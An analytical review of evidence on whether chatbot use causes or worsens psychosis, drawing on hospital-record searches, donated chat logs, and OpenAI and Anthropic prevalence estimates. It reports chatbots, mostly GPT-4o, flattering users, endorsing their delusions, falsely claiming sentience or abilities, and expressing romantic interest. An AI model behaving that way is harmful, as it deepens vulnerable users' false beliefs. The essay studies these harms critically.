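Heavy users would be more than two and a half times as likely to become psychotic, even though the chatbot had harmed nobody.

Recording people's chatbot use before their diagnosis would not fully solve this, because psychotic disorders often begin with a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms that can last months or years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the prodrome of schizophrenia and related disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, when people use generative AI most. A study would have to measure chatbot use before the prodrome began, or assign chatbot use at random.

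### Searching the records of whole services

Neither single cases nor collections of them can show how common the problem is. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a New York Times canvass in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences, but clinicians with nothing to report have less reason to talk to a newspaper. Counts of published cases are no more reliable. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 sources, numbers its sources as cases, so its "Case 21" is an expert commentary about no particular patient.

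Two research teams have instead searched the notes of an entire psychiatric service. They had to search for words, because AI psychosis has no diagnostic code. (Most respondents to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* think it shouldn't be a separate diagnosis.)

| | Vanderbilt, Tennessee | Central Denmark Region |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records the team searched | 215,712 | 53,974 |
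| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Patients with a relevant mention of AI | 73, all with a psychosis diagnosis | 126, with any diagnosis |
| Patients the team judged harmed | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (0.070%) |
| Of these, patients with delusions or psychosis | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (0.020%) |

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the Vanderbilt search. Two raters read the notes and divided the 73 patients into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made psychosis worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

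For each patient with AI psychosis, raters then chose the chatbot's role from a predefined list. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of the delusion in six, and been a catalyst in only three, meaning that it brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One patient fitted no category. The raters classed no chatbot as a "coauthor", meaning one that develops a harmful story together with the user, perhaps because clinicians' notes rarely record who said what.

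The raters agreed on the chatbot's role 83% of the time, but they could still have been wrong. To tell an amplifier from a catalyst, they had to know whether the patient's odd ideas started before the chatbot use began. The notes contain only what the patient or a relative told a clinician afterwards, and the patient may not know which came first.

Bergson and colleagues also say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of Vanderbilt psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, link a chatbot to worsening psychosis, while OpenAI's covers ordinary users in a single week and includes signs unrelated to the chatbot.

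The Danish team of Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard used a looser standard. They searched patients' notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and two of them independently judged whether each note suggested a chatbot had contributed to the patient's symptoms (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Besides the 11 patients with delusions, they found six whose use involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders, some of whom used chatbots to fixate on calories. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

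These numbers can't be turned into a ratio of harm to benefit. A psychiatrist will probably write down that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's delusion, but a patient who used it to write a cover letter has no reason to bring it up.

Both searches must have missed a great deal. Only 126 of the 53,974 Danish patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. If one patient in ten had used one, the notes would have identified only about 2% of the users. By contrast, Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists in which 77% said their patients use AI. Danish psychiatrists didn't routinely ask about chatbot use, and Østergaard calls the cases his team found "the tip of the iceberg". The search terms would also have missed a patient who talked about Replika or just "the AI".

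The true share of patients harmed could be many times higher than 0.013% or 0.070% because of under-recording, or it could be lower because nobody confirmed that a chatbot caused any of these cases. Neither search covers people who never saw a psychiatrist. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who wrongly believed he had made a mathematical discovery, would have counted at Vanderbilt only if he had sought mental health care there and been diagnosed with psychosis.

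### The timing of GPT-4o

Of the 28 AI psychosis cases at Vanderbilt, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known to be sycophantic, but they say their design can't establish causation. If how strongly a chatbot agrees with its users matters, a more sycophantic model should produce more cases.

The raw figure of 24 out of 28 exaggerates the contrast, because about 57% of the study period came after the release. There were 24 cases in the 23 months after the release and four in the 17 months before it, so the monthly rate was about four and a half times as high afterward. Growth in use could explain all of that increase. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 700 million users by July 2025, according to Buck and Maheux. Clinicians may also have started asking patients about chatbots after newspapers began covering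 AI delusions in 2025.

May 2024 may also be the wrong dividing date. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* links a sharp increase in reports to an April 2025 update that made the model more likely to validate users' doubts and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI quickly reversed the update. Comparing the periods before and after May 2024 can't isolate the effect of a brief change made almost a year later.

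Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that, during the same period, ChatGPT also gained memory of earlier conversations. Memory had few effects in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but outside a trial it could help a user return to the same grand theory in conversation after conversation.

Tests of the models suggest that GPT-4o was not the only one to handle delusions badly. A study in JAMA Psychiatry tested three versions of ChatGPT with prompts that a person with psychosis might write. JAMA Network reports that all three often responded inappropriately, though GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly poorly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. This agrees with Ms. A's impression of GPT-5, but she still became ill while using it.

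A better test would count cases per user as people move to less sycophantic models. If models' agreement with users is a major cause, that rate should fall even while total use keeps growing.

### People with no known vulnerability

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who had used chatbots neutrally and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no documented use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis makes people especially vulnerable. Part of the difference may come from how chatbot use gets into the records. Clinicians question new patients closely about the weeks before admission, while patients with a long illness have had years of routine appointments in which to mention neutral uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

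The 61% doesn't show that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, because nobody in a first episode has a history of psychosis. The same was true of people who developed schizophrenia long before chatbots existed.

The patients' other records show that few of them had been free of psychiatric problems. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Even if all three of the others were in a first episode, at least

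17 − 3 = 14

of the 17 first-episode patients had a history of medication. By the same reasoning, at least 13 had a history of outpatient treatment and at least five had been in a psychiatric hospital before. (Some of that treatment may have been for early signs of the same illness.) But these patients all came from a psychiatric service, where such histories are common. Patients who used chatbots neutrally had similar ones, so a psychiatric history didn't distinguish the people whom chatbots seemed to harm.

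The best evidence that a chatbot can affect someone without a known vulnerability is a single Danish case. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then moved on to self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving,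 he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

This man has none of Ms. A's obvious risk factors, so his case counts against any version of the fixed-subgroup hypothesis that relies on a vulnerability doctors can identify in advance. It doesn't refute a version that allows hidden vulnerability, because bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes with no warning and no affected relatives, and people who have it can be well for years between episodes. Østergaard himself suggests in *Chatbots and delusions* that a chatbot might bring on mania less by reinforcing false beliefs than in other ways, such as boosting an elated mood or keeping the user awake. If so, mania may have caused the man's delusions, and a chatbot that disputed them might not have prevented the mania.

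Clinicians tend to doubt that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no vulnerability. Sarma says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that this is unlikely but that "we don't know for sure". In Harvard's *What to Make of AI Psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous warns that media reports may leave out a family history of delusions or schizophrenia. Montag and Becker argue against looking for a single cause in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (2026). Their view fits the liability-threshold model, in which a chatbot can be one cause among many.

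Coincidence will also produce some cases that look like the Danish one. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 113 of 952 young adults, about one in eight, used AI several times a day. If this is typical, about one in eight young people who develop psychosis or mania for unrelated reasons will have been using a chatbot heavily beforehand, and many of them will have told it about their delusions.

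## Chat logs of people who became delusional

Chat logs show who said what, which most clinicians' notes do not. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed logs from 19 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o.

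Some of the logs came through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. Allan Brooks helped the researchers reach participants. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed many of the same participants for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), and Moore and colleagues say these accounts agree with the logs.

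Exposure was mostly far higher than in the month-long trials. The eleven logs with dates average between 6 and 208 messages a day, counting both sides, with a median of 57. Five average fewer than 20 a day, but each of those covers more than two years, so the average could hide several weeks of near-constant use.

### What the chatbots wrote

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context. To check these scores, human raters judged 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's answers.

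| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages (average across users) | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it doesn't have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
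| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The raters confirmed nearly all the claims of sentience, but fewer than a third of the messages flagged for grand significance. If that proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate of grand significance would be about

37.5% × 4/13 = 12%.

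Thirteen messages are too few to correct the figure with any confidence, and the raters barely agreed on this code. The rate of praise is more robust, since after the same reduction more than half of all chatbot messages still praise or encourage the user.

We don't know how unusual this is, because Moore and colleagues had no comparison group. They left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so their study can't show what distinguishes delusional conversations from others. GPT-4o presumably also praised many people who never became delusional. Anthropic has analysed ordinary conversations with its own chatbot, but it used different categories.

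The logs contain some signs of prior vulnerability. Gemini flagged at least five messages reporting a mental disorder for 15 of the 19 users, and at least five about feeling alone or cut off for 16. But the mental disorder code includes self-diagnoses and past illnesses, and raters confirmed only six of the ten messages they checked. People who write thousands of messages about their lives also have many chances to mention hard times. Moore and colleagues had no medical records showing which users had been ill before the chats began.

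### Which messages went with longer conversations

For each code, Moore and colleagues tested whether conversations continued longer after messages with the code than after messages without it, comparing messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. Conversations also continued longer after claims of sentience or grand significance.

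The method can't show whether romance kept people talking. A message halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20 messages after it, while one halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200. Comparing messages at the same relative position is therefore much the same as comparing the lengths of whole conversations. The result would look identical if romance only developed because a conversation had already gone on for hours.

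A few heavy users may also account for much of the link between romance and conversation length. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to the average user but in about 21% of all chatbot messages, so they did so more often with heavy users. Three users supplied 57% of all the messages. If one of them had long romantic conversations and most other people had short practical ones, romance would predict longer conversations even if it didn't prolong any of them.

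### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to test the theory that users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusional statements. They treated each message as either endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the chatbot to its own later messages, and from the user to their own later messages.

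Each pathway has a strength, β, and a decay rate, λ. A delusional message adds 1 to a running total of influence, *z*, which then shrinks every time the person or chatbot being influenced takes a turn:

new *z* = e^(−λ) × (old *z* + number of new delusional messages).

Multiplying *z* by β gives the pathway's contribution to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the estimates for an average participant. It also gives the effect, calculated from β and λ, of one isolated delusional message on the next message in its pathway.

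| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Odds for the next message multiplied by | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

Users have a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users is weaker and lasts longer, but it still halves in less than one turn. By the third message after a single delusional one, the chatbot's effect has fallen to a 10% increase in the user's odds of sending a delusional message, and the user's effect has fallen to a 6% increase in the chatbot's odds.

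The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence raised the odds that the message was delusional more than sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages raised the odds that much for 3% of user messages. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier claims. Mehta and colleagues call the chatbot a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

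If Mehta and colleagues are right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that stopped flattering its user could still continue a delusional story because it had already told part of it. Researchers usually test whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues want them to also test whether it can recover after endorsing one.

### How influence builds up within a session

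Influence accumulates when new delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has worn off. If a delusional message comes every *k* turns, the influence on the message just after it eventually settles at

β × e^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−*k*λ)).

With the estimates above, the formula gives these increases in the odds that the next message will endorse a delusion:

| Chatbot endorses the delusion | Odds for its own next message | Odds for the user's next message |
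|---|---|---|
| Every 10th message | × 2.8 | × 1.7 |
| Every 5th message | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| Every 2nd message | × 9.8 | × 1.9 |
| Every message | × 56 | × 2.5 |

Stacking has a very large effect on the chatbot but a fairly small effect on the user, because the chatbot's direct influence on the user fades too quickly to build up much. Even when every reply is delusional, that influence comes within a few percent of its maximum after four replies.

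The user's own earlier messages matter more than the chatbot's. An average participant who has not yet endorsed the delusion in a conversation has about a 5% chance of doing so in the next message, which rises to 11% if the chatbot endorses it in every reply. If the user has also endorsed it in every message, the chance is 72%, compared with 50% if the chatbot never endorses it. In these estimates, a chatbot does the most harm by getting a user to start making delusional statements, because those statements make the user more likely to continue.

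The real logs also show the chatbot's influence building up. A single chatbot message lost half its effect on the user in less than a turn, but when the chatbot's total influence on a user was high, it tended to stay elevated for about nine of the user's messages.

This could plausibly explain a dose effect within a session. A longer conversation gives a run of delusional messages more chances to start, and once one starts, each message makes the next more likely. But the influence levels off after about a dozen turns, much as belief does when people see a statement repeatedly, so the model gives no reason to expect the 500th message of a run to do more harm than the 50th.

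Mehta and colleagues' analysis also can't show the effects of months of use. They measured the decay of influence in turns, not minutes, so ten messages in an hour count the same as ten in a day. They also assumed that all influence resets to zero at the start of each conversation, which was clearly wrong for some of these users. One had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation.

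### How much the effect varied between people

Under the strict fixed-subgroup hypothesis, a chatbot should influence a few people strongly and everyone else not at all. Mehta and colleagues were surprised to find that the chatbot's influence on users varied less from person to person (standard deviation of β = 0.62) than users' influence on the chatbot (2.39). This might suggest that chatbots affect people fairly uniformly.

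The contrast depends on the scale, however. Users' influence on the chatbot was also much stronger on average. As a share of the average, the variation was

0.62 / 1.25 = 50%

for the chatbot's influence on users and

2.39 / 5.68 = 42%

for the reverse, so in proportion people differed slightly more in how the chatbot affected them. A standard deviation of 0.62 around an average of 1.25 is not very uniform either. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, 95% of people like these have a β between 0.03 and 2.47, which ranges from practically no influence to twice the average.

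With only 19 people, these standard deviations are rough, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.42 to 0.91. The main problem is that everyone in the sample had become delusional, which a larger sample collected in the same way wouldn't fix. If chatbots strongly influenced one person in a thousand and had no effect on the rest, a study that recruited only people who became delusional would include only the susceptible group, and its results would wrongly suggest that people in general are much alike. The result therefore fits the fixed-subgroup hypothesis and the exposure hypothesis equally well.

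### Does the chatbot's influence have to be causal?

Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model, in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Its predictions of the messages were worse by a statistically significant amount, which they take as evidence of a feedback loop. But with 390,000 messages, even a slight improvement is statistically significant, and including the chatbot's influence improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only about 1%.

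The test relies on Granger causality, the idea that if one thing influences another, its past should help predict the other's future. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it, because an unmeasured factor could drive both.

In these logs, the unmeasured factor could be the user's own conviction. Suppose a man who is becoming manic hints that his equations are a message from the future. His message is ambiguous, so it is not coded as delusional. The chatbot responds to the hint by endorsing the idea outright, and his next message is openly delusional. Statistically, the chatbot's reply predicts his next message better than his own previous message does. But the reply may only have reflected what he already believed, and he might have written the same thing next without it.

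Imperfect labels make this more likely. When the automated labels marked a message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed for 67% of user messages and 75% of chatbot messages. The labels also missed about a fifth of the messages on each side that the raters judged delusional. These errors may have biased the estimates rather than just adding noise, because the labelling model saw the three preceding messages as context. A plainly delusional message could have made the model more likely to label the next few as delusional, which would look just like influence that fades over a few turns. Topic could also inflate the chatbot's apparent influence on itself, since a conversation about awakening an AI will contain many delusional messages whether or not each one leads to the next.

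The labels also don't measure belief, and they don't distinguish a chatbot that disputed a delusion from one that changed the subject, because both count as "no". So the model can't show whether disputing the delusions would have helped these users.

The randomised experiments on conspiracy theories show that a chatbot can change what people believe, so it would be surprising if chatbots' apparent influence on users were entirely an illusion. The logs add evidence that something similar may happen, message by message, in conversations that become delusional, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

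### Linking logs to medical records

A chat log rarely shows whether someone was already becoming ill when the conversation began, but a medical record might. In January, UCSF (2026), whose psychiatrists treated Ms. A, announced a joint study with Stanford in which researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. They hope to find markers in the logs that indicate, or even predict, an acute crisis.

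The UCSF team has no results yet. According to UCSF Magazine, it was inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs in fall 2026. Karthik Sarma, who leads the work, wants to know whether people with depression, mania or psychosis use different words with a chatbot, or talk to it more or less.

The dates alone would be useful. If a patient's odd ideas appear in the log weeks before their use increases, heavy use looks more like a symptom, but if use increases first, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. Early symptoms can be too subtle to show up in either record, however. Some patients will also have used chatbots heavily without becoming delusional, and they would provide the comparison that the donated logs lack. SPIRALS, the Stanford project still collecting donated transcripts, recruits with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a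 chatbot?"

Patients at psychiatric clinics don't represent the general population, however, so the study will provide more evidence about which patients are at risk than about whether people without a diagnosis are safe. Patients must also agree to share their chat logs, and someone as suspicious of the chatbot as Ms. A was during her second episode may well refuse.

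## Estimating how many users are affected

Donated chat logs can't show how common delusional conversations are. AI companies can search all their users' conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander estimated the rate by asking people about their friends. OpenAI counts users in a week, Anthropic counts conversations, and Alexander counts acquaintances over roughly a year.

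### OpenAI's count of users

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in both groups, so adding the figures would count them twice. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

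The 560,000 include people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT. *Global burden of schizophrenia in 204 countries and regions* puts the prevalence of schizophrenia at about 276 per 100,000 people, or 0.28%. If it is equally common among ChatGPT's users, about four times as many users have schizophrenia as show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This is plausible, because people with schizophrenia may be well that week, or may use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes. The 0.07% is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill.

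The figure may also miss people who have false beliefs but no other symptoms. For example, Allan Brooks was confidently wrong about mathematics, and a system that looks for psychiatric emergencies might not detect a case like his.

Newer sources update the number of users but not the rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February and gave no new estimate of how many show signs of psychosis. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) appeared in July. By December there were more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. At the old rate of 0.07%, 840,000 weekly users would now show signs of psychosis, but OpenAI has replaced its models since that estimate and the rate may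 have changed.

Rates among people who use ChatGPT as an AI companion are probably much higher. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. Suppose that 8% of ChatGPT's users do so too, and that they include everyone with heightened attachment. The rate of heightened attachment among them would then be

0.15% / 8% = 1.9%,

more than twelve times the published figure.

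### Anthropic's count of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", how far a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

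Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A chart in Anthropic's own summary of the study shows moderate potential in about 1 in 245 and mild potential in about 1 in 60.

The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720. The search covered conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 7,200 in total, so roughly one in ten of those showed signs that the user had adopted the belief. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because a user can adopt a false belief without telling Claude.

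Many of these beliefs are not delusions. Their most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that agrees that a user's ex-boyfriend is a narcissist may be wrong, but the user is not deluded for believing it. In other, much more serious conversations, Claude agreed with some users that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and with others that they were prophets.

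Both rates tended to be higher the more attached, dependent or vulnerable a user seemed. This gradual rise fits the threshold model's prediction better than it fits a sharp divide between safe and vulnerable people. However, the same AI model rated both the user's state and the chatbot's behaviour from the same transcript. A user who writes that agents are following him will probably be rated highly vulnerable, and the same message gives Claude a delusion to confirm. The ratings also cover only one conversation, so they don't show whether the user's state is lasting or temporary.

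The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where problems were rare. In Anthropic's chart, about 0.57% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed signs that Claude had actually distorted the user's beliefs or actions, compared with less than 0.1% for most topics. A companion app, whose users rarely ask for help with code, could have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

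Anthropic also examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also occurred within high-risk topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain it, but a change in who leaves ratings might. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief rated their conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on complaints would miss most of these cases.

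### A survey of friends and relatives

In 2025, Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would be no more likely to respond. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases.

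Alexander assumed that each person had 50 relatives and co-workers, which makes 150 people in all:

77 / (4,156 × 150) = 1 in 8,100.

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as an annual rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To test the method, he asked how many people close to the respondents were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers implied 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This supports his guess of 150 people per respondent, but friends' names are much easier to know than their delusions. The 150 also include people who don't use chatbots, so if only half use them, the rate per user is twice as high.

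Respondents described 66 cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness that began before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but another risk factor | 19 |
| No known risk factor; odd new ideas but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as a romance with a chatbot | 6 |

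Of the 60 relevant cases, 6 were fully psychotic people with no known risk factor, so Alexander put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 240,000.

The strict rate also excludes 19 people with risk factors such as drug use, post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In the threshold model, these are the people a chatbot is most likely to make ill. If a chatbot caused psychosis in all 19, the rate of new cases rises to about 1 in 21,000. On the other hand, respondents rarely know a friend's full psychiatric history, and some of the 25 people might have become ill anyway.

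### Correcting for false positives

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must tolerate some false positives from its system to catch enough real cases. When almost everyone is well, false positives can outnumber real cases even at a tiny error rate.

Let *p* be the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania. Sensitivity is the share of these users that the system flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The system flags

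sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

of all users. Suppose that sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.95%. Setting the flagged share to 0.07% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.0007 − 0.0005) / (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.025%.

Out of every 100,000 users, the system would flag 70, of whom 20 would have real signs and 50 would be false alarms. It would also miss five users with real signs. At these rates, the system would flag 560,000 of 800 million users, while about 200,000 would have real signs, including those it missed.

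OpenAI's announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detection system. The 80% sensitivity is the share of delusional user messages that the automated labels in *The Dynamics of Delusion* caught, and OpenAI's system may perform differently. The 99.95% specificity is a guess, and the estimate of how many users are affected depends heavily on it.

| Assumed specificity | True share of users | Share of flagged users who are real cases |
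|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.088% | 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 86% |
| 99.97% | 0.050% | 57% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.93%, the system would flag 0.07% of a population in which nobody had any signs at all.

OpenAI could measure false alarms fairly easily by having clinicians read a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among millions of ordinary conversations. For example, in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real mental health conversations with an AI, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to see how often the system had missed a user at risk of suicide or self-harm and offered no help. If reviewers find no failures in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. That is seven times the rate OpenAI reported for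 psychosis and mania. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.01% would take 30,000 conversations.

False alarms can also look like a dose-response effect. Suppose a system wrongly flags one message in 200,000 as a sign of psychosis. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a 0.5% chance. Heavy users would seem ten times as likely to show signs of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

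Anthropic's figures could contain similar errors. Its model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a moderate conversation rated severe would still count as agreement under this standard. Moderate conversations are over five times as common as severe ones. If the model wrongly rated 5% of them as severe, they would account for 0.02 percentage points, or more than a quarter, of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe.

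### From conversations to people

Anthropic's rates are shares of conversations, and its researchers did not track users from one conversation to the next. The number of people affected depends on whether the same users keep having these conversations.

Assume that a regular user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. If each one independently has a 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential, the chance of at least one in a year is

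1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵²⁰ = 33%.

At the other extreme, the same few people could have all of the severe conversations and no other kind, in which case only 0.076% of users would be affected. The data are therefore compatible with either a third of regular users or fewer than one in a thousand having had such a conversation.

The true number must be somewhere in between. Assuming that only some users ever have these conversations, the next table shows how the estimate changes with how often those users have them.

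| Share of an affected user's conversations that count | Users with severe potential (from 0.076%) | Users with signs that a false belief took hold (from 0.048%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| 50% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.76% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Spread at random over all users | 33% | 22% |

OpenAI reported that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Assuming the average user sends 25 messages a week, about 0.25% of users would have at least one flagged message if these were spread at random. The reported share of users is lower, so the flagged messages are concentrated in fewer people, who average between three and four each. This makes the earlier figures of 33% and 22%, which assume a random spread, unlikely, although ChatGPT's messages may cluster differently from Claude's conversations.

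Converting OpenAI's weekly figure into a yearly one raises the same problem. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07% of users, if the same people showed signs every week, to 3.6%, if they were different people each week. If signs typically last eight weeks, which is another assumption, about 0.5% of users would show them during a year. The correction for false positives lowers this to about 0.2%.

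### Psychotic episodes that would happen anyway

Some ChatGPT users will develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users become ill at this rate,

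1.2 billion × 26.6 / 100,000 = 319,000

of them will have a first psychotic episode in a year, or about 6,100 a week, even if chatbots are harmless.

The incidence could be lower or higher. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* covered 17 areas in six countries and found 21.4 cases per 100,000 people a year, which would give 257,000 episodes. Young people have higher rates. Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* reports that the rate among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario has reached nearly 100 per 100,000.

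If the share of heavy users that Buck and Maheux found among young adults is typical, about 38,000 of the 319,000 will happen to be using AI several times a day when they fall ill. Even if only one in ten of them discusses their delusions with ChatGPT, there would be 3,800 alarming transcripts a year, or about ten a day.

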